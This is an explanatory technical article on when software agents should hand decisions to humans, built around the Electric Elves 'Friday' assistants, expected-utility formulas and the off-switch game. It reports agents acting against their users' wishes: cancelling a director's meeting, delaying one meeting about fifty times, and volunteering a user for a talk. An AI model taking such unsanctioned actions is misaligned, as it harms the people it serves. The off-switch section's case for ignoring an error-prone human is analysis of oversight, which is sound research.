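# When an agent should wait for a human and when it should decide alone: the mathematics of transfer-of-control strategies

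## What problem does a transfer-of-control strategy solve?

Adjustable autonomy is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with software agents that can vary how much they decide for themselves. The designers of such an agent have to settle when it should act alone and when it should hand a decision to a person. One answer is a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps, planned in advance, for handing a decision over, taking it back, or postponing its deadline. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) introduced the idea at the University of Southern California in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, after a simpler scheme had made mistakes with their own calendars.

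That scheme ran inside the Electric Elves, a set of office assistants that served a research group at the university's Information Sciences Institute in 2000. Each member of the group had an assistant program called Friday, which could order lunch, offer its user as a speaker for research meetings, and handle problems with scheduled meetings. According to *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002), Friday tracked its user's whereabouts through the calendar, activity on the user's computer, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it. When the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, Friday sent a message to a phone or handheld computer asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it, or let it go ahead without the user.

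The assistant, Friday, had to tell colleagues whether its user was coming to a meeting. If Friday said nothing, the other attendees would be left waiting. If it wrongly announced that the user would not attend, the meeting might go ahead without someone who was needed. The user usually knew the right answer and Friday often did not, so it had good reason to ask. But a user who was late for a meeting might well be driving and unable to reply.

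### Two decision trees and a timeout

The first version of Friday learned its behaviour from examples. It used C4.5, a standard program that turns past cases into a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests that ends in a recommendation. According to *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000), each assistant learned two trees. The action tree predicted what the user would want done about the meeting from eleven attributes, such as the meeting's time and place, the number of attendees, and the user's seniority and current location. The permission tree used twelve attributes to predict whether the user would want Friday to check first. The training data came from a dialogue box in which the user chose a remedy and indicated with a tick-box whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations.

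The researchers tried this for two weeks on five people with real meeting schedules and report results for two of the more experienced users. One user's assistant stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user let it act alone. The other user's assistant kept making errors, apparently because the user chose a different remedy each time, and that user gave it no autonomy. Twenty cases for one person and ten for the other are tiny samples for trees with about a dozen attributes. The distrustful user's assistant also had to ask every time, and neither tree specified what to do if the user didn't answer, a problem that better predictions would not have solved.

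At first, Friday kept waiting for its user to reply. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because the missing person's assistant had sent them no word. Scerri and colleagues then added a time limit: if the user had not replied after five minutes, Friday carried out whatever the action tree recommended. They report that performance improved, but once the system was running around the clock, it produced four failures serious enough for them to list.

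In the most embarrassing case, Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. It had over-generalised from its training examples, and no timeout is mentioned here, so it seems that the decision trees let Friday act. *Electric Elves*, a project paper that Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues wrote while the trees were still in use, had already offered a possible explanation for wrong cancellations. The learning algorithm, C4.5, ignores how serious a mistake is, so it counts a needless five-minute delay and a cancelled meeting with the boss as one error each. A rule for choosing between asking and acting has to include the harm a wrong action would do, which Friday's rule left out.

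A fixed timeout caused David Pynadath's Friday agent to cancel the group's weekly research meeting. The permission tree had given the decision to Pynadath, but when he didn't answer within five minutes, control returned to Friday, which had learned nothing new and was no better at making the decision than before. A fixed timeout ends the wait but ignores whether the agent is fit to take over. Friday could have delayed the meeting a little to give Pynadath more time to answer, which would have been much less disruptive than cancelling it.

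Another Friday delayed its meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Each time, it correctly applied a learned rule. One five-minute delay is harmless, but fifty add up to about four hours, and everyone else who had planned to attend gets fifty notices. The rule depended only on the current situation, so Friday never compared the whole series of short delays with a single long one.

Finally, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give. Chalupsky and colleagues report that Friday tried asking him first. When the time limit passed, it fell back on its learned rule, which was wrong, again because of a few unrepresentative examples. Both the decision trees and the timeout contributed to this failure. Asking first would have been an adequate safeguard against a bad rule if Friday had waited for the reply or looked for a way to manage without one.

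How much should anyone conclude from this? These are four anecdotes from people whose own calendars suffered, with no count of how many decisions the same system got right. Pynadath and colleagues, writing earlier, knew of wrong cancellations in only "one or two instances". Over-generalisation is also an ordinary fault of learning from too little data, and Scerri and colleagues concede that with a very large number of examples C4.5 might in theory have learned its way out of trouble. The director's meeting is therefore fairly weak evidence that the agent needed a new kind of plan; more data, or a learner that weighed its errors, might have saved it. The failures involving silence and repetition are stronger evidence. A perfect prediction of what a user wants done still leaves open how long to wait for that user, and what to do in the meantime. (The group later replaced the trees with a planning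 method, and reports that none of the four mistakes happened again.)

### The problem and the notation

Scerri and colleagues describe the situation with six elements: an agent, its role, a joint activity, coordination constraints, a decision, and the parties able to make that decision. The constraints tie the agent's role to the roles of the other participants, for instance by requiring everybody to arrive at the same time. Performing the role requires the decision, and the agent itself is usually one of the parties able to make it. The same six elements describe the choice of a speaker for the research meeting, which the Elves handled as an auction with bids from the members' assistants.

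| Ingredient | Attending a meeting | Choosing a speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Friday | The auctioneer agent |
| Joint activity | The attendees meet | The group holds its research meeting |
| Role | Get the user there at the scheduled time | Run the auction for the speaking slot |
| Coordination constraints | Everyone arrives together | A capable, willing speaker gets the slot with time to prepare |
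| Decision | Will the user attend? | Close the bidding now, or wait for more bids? |
| Parties able to decide | The user, Friday | The human team leader, the auctioneer agent |

The agent can transfer control of the decision to any of the parties, including itself, as often as it likes. It can also change the coordination constraints, which here means postponing the decision. A postponement relieves the time pressure by a set amount but has a drawback. Delaying a meeting by 15 minutes, for example, annoys everyone else. When the agent hands over control, it can't be sure when an answer will come or how good it will be. If it sent the request by email, it may not even know whether the human has read it. The agent aims to do as well as possible for the team, so it considers the colleagues' wasted time as well as the user's convenience.

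A transfer-of-control strategy strings these actions together. The agent works through them in order until whoever holds control makes the decision, at which point the rest of the plan lapses. The notation gives each action a letter, with H for the human, A for the agent and D for a postponement, and a number in brackets sets a limit on the wait. (The 2002 paper often writes e, for "entity", in place of H.) Read aloud, the strategies that matter most come out as follows:

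- **H**: "Ask the human, and leave the decision there however long it takes."
- **A**: "The agent decides at once."
- **H(5)A**: "Ask the human. If five minutes pass with no answer, the agent decides."
- **HDA**: "Ask the human. If no answer comes, postpone and keep waiting. If there is still no answer, the agent decides."

Notation without times, such as HA or HDA, means by convention that the agent makes each move at the best possible moment, which has to be calculated. In the general form H(T)A, T stands for any takeover time, and in H(5)A, T is five minutes.

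In this notation, Friday's original design used A for some decisions and H for the others, and the repaired design replaced H with H(5)A. The timeout that caused so much trouble was therefore already a transfer-of-control strategy. Scerri and colleagues calculate that H(5)A does well when Friday's decision would be about as good as the user's, and very badly when the user's would be around ten times better. Friday used it in both situations, and had no way to choose a different strategy when the stakes or the user's whereabouts changed.

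There are many possible strategies. By the formal definition, a strategy starts with a transfer of control, after which transfers and postponements may follow in any order. With one human, one agent and one kind of postponement, that gives 2 possible sequences of one action, 6 of two actions and 18 of three, not counting the choice of timings. The paper puts the number of strategies at the order of |E|^k, where |E| is the number of parties and k the maximum length, but this leaves out postponements. The definition is slightly too strict for the system it came from, since the deployed assistants often began by postponing. Many of the sequences are also pointless. For example, an agent that can always decide instantly has no use for any step after A. The problem is to pick the strategy with the highest expected utility from those that remain.

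### Expected utility, density and response rate

Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a driver has two routes to work. The motorway takes 20 minutes nine days out of ten and 70 minutes on the tenth, which averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 25 minutes. The back road always takes 30, so the motorway is usually the better choice. But if the driver is going to the airport, the 70-minute journey means a missed flight, which the driver considers as bad as 300 minutes on the road. The motorway's average rises to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 48, and the back road becomes the better choice. The probabilities are the same, but the bad outcome is now worse. C4.5 did not take into account how bad the outcome would be when Friday cancelled the director's meeting.

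The model measures decision quality with the same kind of average, the expected value of a party's decision before subtracting any losses from waiting. A party that rarely makes mistakes can still have low decision quality if those mistakes are disastrous.

We can describe the uncertain timing of an answer with a probability density, which spreads probability over a stretch of time. The chance that the answer arrives in a given interval is the area under the density curve over that interval. If a parcel is equally likely to arrive at any moment between noon and four o'clock, the density is 0.25 per hour, and the chance of a delivery between one o'clock and half past is 0.25 × 0.5, or one in eight. If the delivery firm narrows the window to half an hour, the density rises to 2 per hour, but the area over the whole window is still 1. Scerri and colleagues describe the human's reply time with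 such a density and integrate it to get the chance of an answer before a given time. They also state that the density's values lie between 0 and 1, which is a slip, because a density can exceed 1, as it does for the half-hour window.

An agent that has already been waiting for a while needs to know something slightly different, namely how likely an answer is now, given that none has come so far. This is the response rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate. Imagine sending a text message to a hundred friends. Forty reply in the first ten minutes and six more in the eleventh. Six out of the original hundred makes a density of about 0.06 per minute. But only sixty people were still silent when the eleventh minute began, and six out of sixty makes a response rate of about 0.1 per minute. In symbols, if f(t) is the density and F(t) the chance of a reply by time t, the response rate is

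h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

The simplest assumption is that the response rate never changes, so a user who has been silent for an hour is just as likely to answer in the next minute as one who received the message a moment ago. The 2002 paper calls this "Markovian" and uses it for most of its worked cases, on the grounds that it reasonably approximates people moving around during the day. With a constant rate ρ, the density is f(t) = ρ·exp(−ρt), the average wait is 1/ρ, and the chance of an answer within T minutes is 1 − exp(−ρT).

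That last formula shows how badly a single timeout suited the Electric Elves. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes for a user at a workstation, an hour for one reached on a handheld computer, and two days for a question about giving a presentation. If the response rate is constant in each case, about 63% of workstation replies arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld replies and fewer than two in a thousand replies about presentations do. The averages are rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. With a five-minute limit, Friday was bound to take back nearly every presentation decision it handed over, so Tambe's unwanted talk was predictable.

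### One decision at a time

The model covers only what Scerri and colleagues call a "single, isolated decision". In practice, a user with many requests waiting is less likely to answer any one of them promptly, so each request affects the response rate for the others, but the model takes that rate as given. It also leaves out the plans of other agents. If a colleague's Friday is about to delay the same meeting anyway, the agent may not need to ask the user at all. The notation also doesn't allow the agent to ask two people at once, hand over only part of a decision, or act provisionally and let the human reverse the action. The first decision anyone makes is final, even if the user replies a minute later.

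## How is the expected utility of a strategy calculated?

Suppose first that the human always answers instantly. An agent is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is better than doing nothing. If the agent first describes the action to a human who knows how it will turn out, the human will allow it if it is good and veto it if it is bad. This raises the expected utility to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The human's information is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4, and the agent should ask if interrupting the human lowers utility by less than 4.

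Decision theorists have studied this difference, the value of information, since the 1960s. Uncertainty alone doesn't give a question value. If an agent doesn't know whether an action is worth 10 or 1 but would take it in either case, the answer is worth nothing to it. Scerri and colleagues list an earlier approach to adjustable autonomy in which the agent hands over control whenever uncertainty is high, and under that rule this agent would ask anyway.

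### Thresholds for asking

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, expressed the comparison as thresholds on a probability. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

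Acting has one utility if the user wants the service and a lower one if not, so its expected utility is a straight line in p. Doing nothing gives another straight line, and the two cross at a threshold p*. With only these two options, LookOut should act when p is above p* and do nothing when it is below. Asking adds a third line. A user who doesn't want an appointment usually finds a question less annoying than an unwanted calendar window, but a user who does want one would prefer LookOut to act without asking. The line for asking therefore usually lies above the line for acting when p is low, and below it when p is high. If asking is ever the best option, it is best in a middle range of p, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

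Those thresholds can be derived from the opening example. Let p be the chance that the action is good and c the utility lost by interrupting. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, asking is worth 10p − c, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above c/10, and beats acting when p is below 1 − c/10. If c is 1, the agent should ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If c is 5, the thresholds meet at 0.5 and asking never beats both alternatives.

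The thresholds also depend on the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises p*, and that holding back does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. If the user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited for a time that depended on p, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. But Horvitz's equations for acting and holding back don't include a cost of delay, so they can't be used to calculate how long the program should wait.

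### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, arrived at the same quantity while asking when a robot would have reason to leave its own off switch working. In their game the robot can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know U. Its incentive to defer is

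Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The first term is what the robot can expect if it defers, and the second is the best it can do alone. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, in which case Δ can never be negative. For the 60/40 action, Δ = 6 − 2 = 4, the value of information again.

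The guarantee disappears if the human makes enough mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong call with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε, and Δ falls to 4 − 10ε. Once the human is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by ignoring the human. The threshold is 40% because a robot that acts without deferring is also wrong 40% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch.

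Their own account of human error is more forgiving than a fixed ε, because it has people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the robot is unsure and the human responds to the action's value, and less when the robot strongly favors one choice and the human often overrules it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

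A robot that already knows U has nothing to gain from deferring. The definition of Δ gives −U·(1 − π) for a good action and U·π for a bad one, and neither can be positive. (The equation in *The Off-Switch Game* swaps these two cases, but its conclusion is correct.) Uncertainty can give a robot a reason to defer, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty makes it defer more and achieve less.

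*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the instant-answer rule to agents built on large language models. The model assigns probabilities to the user's possible intentions, simulates answers to each question it might ask, and estimates how much each answer would improve its final choice. The average improvement, minus a fixed penalty c for asking, is the question's net value. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops when none is positive. The paper tests the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, and reports that it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Nobody has to choose a confidence threshold for each task. But the rule looks only one question ahead, so the agent stops when no single question has positive net value, even if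 two together would. The penalty c also doesn't depend on how long the user takes to reply.

### The four inputs

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies when agents should seek clarification during long tasks, counts both interruption and latency as drawbacks of asking a question. Subtracting a fixed amount of utility can't capture latency, because the agent learns how long an answer takes only by waiting, and it can stop waiting at any point. The model that Scerri and colleagues built for the Electric Elves accounts for this with four inputs.

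In the opening example, the agent's decision quality is 2 and the informed human's is 6, so the quality gap g, the human's quality minus the agent's, is the value of information. Either party's quality may change over time. For example, people can usually judge better whether they will make a meeting as its start approaches. Scerri and colleagues treat quality as constant in their worked cases. They consider this reasonable for decisions about static facts or preferences, but less so when new information keeps arriving.

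The second input is the reply-time density f(t), with F(t) again the chance of an answer by time t.

The wait cost W(t) is the total harm that delay has done to the team if the decision is still unmade at time t. It depends on the role, since a late decision about a large meeting wastes more people's time than one about a chat between two colleagues. It never falls as time passes, and it stops growing at the deadline. The deadline doesn't force a decision, but waiting past it does no further harm.

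The last input is postponement. A postponement immediately reduces utility, but it also sets back the clock that determines wait costs by an amount v, called its value. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, wait costs return to the low level they had 15 minutes earlier. The strategies A, H and H(T)A don't use this input, and whether a postponement is worthwhile is calculated separately.

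A running example puts numbers on the other three. Imagine a decision between two options, where the right one is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. The human always picks the right option, so the human's decision quality is 10. The agent picks it 70% of the time, which gives a quality of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and the gap g is 6. The human's reply takes ten minutes on average, with a constant response rate of 0.1 per minute. With t in minutes, the wait cost is

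W(t) = 0.2·exp(0.2t).

The cost of waiting starts at 0.20 and doubles about every three and a half minutes, reaching 0.54 after five minutes, 1.48 after ten, 10.9 after twenty and 80.7 after half an hour. It is above zero before anyone has waited because Scerri and colleagues chose the formula ω·exp(ωt), in which ω sets both the starting level and the growth rate. As long as somebody eventually decides, every strategy incurs that initial 0.20, so it doesn't affect which is best. There is no deadline unless one is stated.

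### Adding up the possible endings

A decision made at time t is worth the decision quality of whoever makes it, minus W(t). The expected utility of a whole strategy is the average of this value over the ways the strategy could end.

For simplicity, suppose the human is equally likely to reply after 5 minutes or after 20. Under H, the agent waits for the reply. The early reply is worth 10 − 0.54 = 9.46 and the late one 10 − 10.92 = −0.92, so H is worth 4.27 on average. Under H(10)A, the early reply is still worth 9.46, but if no reply has come by ten minutes, the agent decides for itself and gets 4 − 1.48 = 2.52. The average is 5.99, which is higher than under H because taking over reduces the penalty for delay by more than it reduces the quality of the decision.

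When the reply could come at any moment, the average becomes an integral, which adds up the value of an answer at each instant multiplied by the probability of an answer then. Write Q_H and Q_A for the decision qualities of the human and the agent. If the agent decides at once, and can do so instantly, no integral is necessary:

EU(A) = Q_A − W(0).

H(T)A can end in two ways. Either the human answers before T, or the agent takes over at T. With constant decision qualities, its expected utility is

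EU(H(T)A) = Q_H·F(T) − ∫₀ᵀ f(t)·W(t) dt + (1 − F(T))·(Q_A − W(T)).

Q_H·F(T) is the value of the human's decision multiplied by the chance of getting it by T. The integral is the expected utility lost by waiting for answers that arrive before T. In the last term, 1 − F(T) is the chance that the human has not answered by T, and the bracket is what the agent's own decision is worth by then. If quality changes over time, Q_H moves inside the integral as a function of t, and Q_A takes its value at T. If T is zero, the human has no time to answer and the formula reduces to the one for A.

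For H, the agent keeps waiting after the deadline, which we can call L, but the wait cost no longer rises:

EU(H) = Q_H − ∫₀ᴸ f(t)·W(t) dt − (1 − F(L))·W(L).

The last term of the published equation contains W(D), although D normally stands for a postponement. The journal's copy also has W(D), so this isn't a transcription error. The term has to be the wait cost at the deadline, which matches the worked formula in the paper's appendix.

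The formulas for both strategies implicitly assume that the human will eventually answer, but some people never see the message. Scerri and colleagues write the chance of silence at T as the integral of the reply density from T to infinity, which equals 1 − F(T) only if a reply is certain to come eventually. If a fifth of requests in the running example were never answered and the rest followed the usual pattern, H(10)A would be worth 6.03. The integral version gives 5.52 because it leaves out the fifth of cases in which the agent waits ten minutes and then decides. Replacing the integral with 1 − F(T) corrects this by including both late and missing replies. The formula for H is harder to correct, because a human who never answers leaves the decision unmade, and the calculation then needs a value for an unmade decision.

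### The running example worked through

A is worth 4 − 0.20 = 3.80.

For H(10)A, the chance of a reply within ten minutes is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%, so the human's answers contribute 0.632 × 10 = 6.32. The expected wait cost before those answers is

∫₀¹⁰ 0.1·exp(−0.1t) × 0.2·exp(0.2t) dt = 0.02·∫₀¹⁰ exp(0.1t) dt = 0.34.

In the remaining 37% of cases, the agent takes over and makes a decision worth 4 − 1.48 = 2.52. That contributes 0.368 × 2.52 = 0.93. The total is 6.32 − 0.34 + 0.93 = 6.91.

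An instant answer would be worth 6 more than A, the full quality gap. H(10)A gains 3.11, a little over half of that. Of the shortfall, 2.21 comes from the 37% of cases in which the agent gives up and decides itself, at lower quality, and only 0.69 comes from extra waiting. The balance between these two losses changes quickly as T grows. H(1)A is worth 4.33 and H(25)A is worth 4.83, so the choice of takeover time matters about as much as the choice of strategy.

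With no deadline, H has an expected utility of minus infinity, even though the human's decision is perfect and the average reply takes only ten minutes. The chance that the human is still silent halves about every seven minutes, but the wait cost doubles about every three and a half minutes, so each further minute adds more to the expected cost than the one before. Replies in the first half-hour contribute 3.8 to the expected cost, replies in the first hour 80, and replies in the first hour and a half over 1,600, and the total keeps growing without limit as later replies are included.

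The harm from a meeting is finite, so the model uses a deadline to cap the wait cost. With a deadline at 30 minutes, replies before the deadline contribute 3.82 to the expected wait cost and replies after it contribute 4.02, so the expected utility of H is 2.17. The human takes longer than 30 minutes to reply only one time in twenty, but those cases account for more than half the expected cost.

| Strategy | Expected decision quality | Expected wait cost | Expected utility |
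|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 0.20 | 3.80 |
| H(10)A | 7.79 | 0.89 | 6.91 |
| H, deadline at 30 minutes | 10.00 | 7.83 | 2.17 |
| H, no deadline | 10.00 | no limit | minus infinity |

Calculating H from the average reply time alone overstates its value. The cost of waiting accelerates, so a longer-than-average wait adds more cost than an equally shorter one removes, and the expected cost is much higher than the cost of an average wait. Using only the ten-minute average gives a waiting cost of 1.48 and a value of 8.52 for H, which would be the highest in the table.

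The off-switch result can fail when the human's reply is delayed. In the off-switch game, deferring to a rational human is at least as good as acting because the reply takes no time. Here the human never makes a mistake, but because of the delay, an agent choosing between H and A should still choose A.

### The general formulas

For constant response rates and exponential costs, the integrals have exact solutions, which Scerri and colleagues print in their appendix. Let ρ be the response rate and ω the growth rate of the wait cost. The product of the reply density and the wait cost is then ρω·exp((ω − ρ)t), which is easy to integrate. Putting the terms together gives, for a takeover no later than the deadline,

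EU(H(T)A) = Q_H − g·exp(−ρT) − [ω²·exp((ω − ρ)T) − ρω] / (ω − ρ).

For H with a deadline at L,

EU(H) = Q_H − [ω²·exp((ω − ρ)L) − ρω] / (ω − ρ).

The paper arranges the symbols differently, but its formulas are algebraically the same as these, and they give 6.91 and 2.17 for the running example. The last term is the expected wait cost. It has the same form in both formulas, with L in place of T, because the wait cost stops growing at the deadline. An agent that waits until L therefore incurs the same wait cost whether it then takes over or keeps waiting, and only the quality of the decision differs. Continuing to wait gives the better decision, so taking over at the 30-minute deadline would be slightly worse, at 1.87 against 2.17.

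If ρ and ω are equal, the formulas divide zero by zero and a program that uses them will fail. In that case, the integral gives an expected wait cost of ω + ω²T, which rises without limit as T grows. Without a deadline, H has a finite expected utility only if replies come faster than costs grow, so that ρ is greater than ω. The expected wait cost is then ρω/(ρ − ω). With the running example's costs, this requires an average reply time of less than five minutes. H with no deadline is worth 9.60 if the user takes two and a half minutes on average, and minus infinity if the user takes ten.

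The value of H depends heavily on the choice of an exponential wait cost. Scerri and colleagues say they chose an exponential partly because a big delay is much worse than a small one and partly because it makes the mathematics cleaner, though a polynomial would also have been possible. Suppose the wait cost instead rose in a straight line from zero to the same 1.48 at ten minutes, and kept rising at that rate. H would then be worth 8.52, making it the best of the three strategies. Scerri and colleagues conclude that the Electric Elves should never use H, but they calculated that with exponential costs. Accelerating costs are plausible when a room full of people is waiting for a meeting to start, at least until people leave, but less plausible for a question about a talk two weeks away.

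The deadline can determine whether H ranks above A. If the harm from delay grows exponentially until a deadline at 25 minutes, H has an expected utility of 5.33, which is better than A. With a deadline at 35 minutes, H falls to −3.05, which is worse than A. An agent choosing between the two would need to know, to within a few minutes, when the harm stops growing. H(10)A has an expected utility of 6.91 in all of these cases because the agent takes over before any of the deadlines.

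### Charging for the interruption

Unlike the value-of-information rule, these formulas don't subtract a penalty for interrupting the human. Scerri and colleagues write that interrupting a user has high costs, but their utilities for H and H(T)A include only decision quality and waiting. A fixed penalty is easy to subtract. In the running example, H(10)A has an expected utility 3.11 higher than A, so asking is still worthwhile if the penalty is less than that.

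A single cost is a little crude, however. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), which cites both Horvitz and Scerri and colleagues as predecessors, assigns separate costs to notifying the human, the human's time in answering, and delay. In its model, an agent that finds the answer elsewhere can withdraw its question and incur only the notification cost. The same applies to H(T)A if the agent withdraws the question when it takes over. Suppose a notification costs 0.5 and an answer costs the human 1. The agent always incurs the first cost but incurs the second only 63% of the time, so the expected utility of H(10)A falls by 1.13 to 5.77, still well above that of A.

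## When should the agent stop waiting and decide for itself?

The ten minutes in H(10)A were an arbitrary choice. Taking over after one minute or after 25 was much worse, so the best takeover time lies somewhere between the two. In a footnote, Scerri and colleagues suggest finding it by setting the derivative of the expected utility to zero and solving, but they don't show the working.

Suppose T minutes have passed with no reply, and the agent can either decide now or wait one more second. The chance of an answer in that second is the response rate h(T) times the length of the second, and an answer would improve the decision by the quality gap g. Whether or not the human answers, the wait cost grows at the rate W′(T), the slope of the cost curve at T. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as h(T)·g is larger than W′(T).

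### The takeover condition, line by line

The expected utility to differentiate is

EU(H(T)A) = Q_H·F(T) − ∫₀ᵀ f(t)·W(t) dt + (1 − F(T))·(Q_A − W(T)).

Its three terms change with T as follows.

- Q_H·F(T) has the derivative Q_H·f(T), because the density f is the slope of F.
- The integral, with its minus sign, has the derivative −f(T)·W(T), because moving the upper limit adds the value of the integrand there.
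- The last term is a product, and its derivative is −f(T)·(Q_A − W(T)) − (1 − F(T))·W′(T).

In the sum, −f(T)·W(T) from the integral cancels +f(T)·W(T) from the product. What remains is

dEU/dT = g·f(T) − (1 − F(T))·W′(T).

Since f(T) = h(T)·(1 − F(T)), this is the same as

dEU/dT = (1 − F(T))·[h(T)·g − W′(T)].

The factor in front is the chance that the human is still silent at T, which is never negative, so the sign depends on the bracket. The utility can only level off where

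h(T)·g = W′(T).

The total wait cost W(T) cancels because it is the same whether the human answers or the agent takes over at time T. Only its slope affects when the agent should take over, so harm that delay has already done is irrelevant. If a room full of people has been waiting for fifteen minutes, the agent should weigh the harm of another minute's delay when deciding whether to give up on the human, and ignore the time already lost.

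The response rate in the condition already takes the silence so far into account. An agent that fixes its takeover time in advance will therefore take over at the same moment as one that reconsiders every minute, provided that neither learns anything while waiting except that no answer has come.

If the qualities change over time, the product rule gives one more term, for the slope of the agent's own quality:

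h(T)·g(T) + Q_A′(T) = W′(T).

An agent that learns while it waits has a second reason to wait, besides the chance of an answer. With no human to ask, h is zero, and the agent should wait until its information stops improving faster than the harm from delay grows. The rate at which the human's judgement is improving at T doesn't enter the condition, because the agent never receives an answer after T.

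Learning doesn't always justify a longer wait, because it also narrows the gap. Suppose the agent's quality in the running example starts at 4 and rises by 0.2 a minute. After T minutes the gap is 6 − 0.2T, so the left side of the condition is 0.1 × (6 − 0.2T) + 0.2. Learning changes the left side by 0.2 × (1 − 0.1T), which is positive only during the first ten minutes, the average reply time. The best takeover time is 13.0 minutes, half a minute earlier than for an agent that doesn't learn.

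### The best takeover time in the running example

With a constant response rate ρ and the exponential wait cost, whose slope is ω²·exp(ωt), the takeover condition becomes ρ·g = ω²·exp(ωT). Taking logarithms gives

T* = (1/ω)·ln(ρ·g/ω²).

If ρ·g is smaller than ω², the formula gives a negative number. Costs then rise too fast from the start to justify waiting, so the agent should decide at once and T* is zero.

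In the running example, ρ·g is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and ω² is 0.04. Their ratio is 15, so the agent should stop waiting at T* = 5 × ln 15 = 13.5 minutes. Its expected utility is then 7.10, which is 3.30 more than if it decided at once.

| Takeover time T (minutes) | Chance of still waiting at T | Gain from waiting, per minute | Cost of waiting, per minute | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.04 | 3.80 |
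| 5 | 61% | 0.60 | 0.11 | 5.90 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6.91 |
| 13.5 | 26% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7.10 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.60 | 2.18 | 6.43 |
| 30 | 5% | 0.60 | 16.14 | 1.87 |

At the start, the gain from waiting another minute is fifteen times the loss. By the thirtieth minute, the loss is 27 times the gain, but utility doesn't fall further because the agent is still waiting in only one case out of twenty. The utility curve is fairly flat near its peak, and deciding three minutes too early or too late lowers utility by only 0.14.

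Under this formula, an agent should wait longer for a human who answers quickly than for one who answers slowly. If replies take five minutes on average instead of ten, T* rises to 17.0 minutes. If they take an hour, T* falls to 4.6 minutes, because each minute of waiting adds very little to the chance of an answer. If the average is more than 150 minutes, the agent shouldn't ask at all.

Friday's users took an average of five minutes to respond at a workstation and an hour on a handheld. With the running example's costs and qualities, Friday's fixed limit of five minutes would have been about right for the handheld and much too short for the workstation, where H(5)A is worth 7.39 and H(17)A is worth 8.92. Those costs are invented, so the comparison can't show what Friday's real limits should have been. It does suggest that designers may do better to give slow responders less time than fast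 ones. For the handheld, even the best timer is worth just 0.15 more than deciding at once, and a small penalty for interrupting the user would cancel that gain.

The quality gap g affects T* much less than the growth rate of costs ω does. When T* is positive, doubling g always lengthens it by the time the cost of waiting takes to double, about three and a half minutes here. Even a tenfold increase in g adds only eleven and a half minutes, whereas halving ω to 0.1 lengthens T* from 13.5 minutes to 41.

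A fixed penalty for interrupting the human with a question, such as the 0.5 for notification used earlier, affects whether asking is worthwhile but not T*. A penalty that applies when the human answers, such as 1 for the time spent, makes each answer less valuable and so acts like a smaller gap g. With g reduced from 6 to 5, T* is 12.6 minutes, and the strategy is worth 5.87 after both penalties.

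### When a timer is useless

The running example has a single best takeover time because the gain from waiting stays level while the penalty per minute keeps rising. Other response rates and penalties change the shape of the utility curve, and sometimes the agent should not set a timer at all.

If the response rate is constant and the wait cost rises linearly by c a minute, the bracket in the derivative is ρ·g − c, which doesn't depend on T. If it is positive, every extra minute of waiting is worthwhile, and the agent should leave the decision with the human indefinitely. If it is negative, the agent shouldn't have asked. In the running example ρ·g is 0.6, so with the linear cost considered earlier, about 0.15 a minute, the utility rises steadily with T towards the 8.52 of H. With a cost of 0.70 a minute, it would fall from the start. At exactly 0.60, every takeover time gives the same utility.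 No timeout does better than both A and H in any of these cases.

A zero derivative can also mark the worst moment to take over. To tell a peak from a trough, differentiate once more. At a point where the bracket is zero,

d²EU/dT² = (1 − F(T))·[h′(T)·g − W″(T)],

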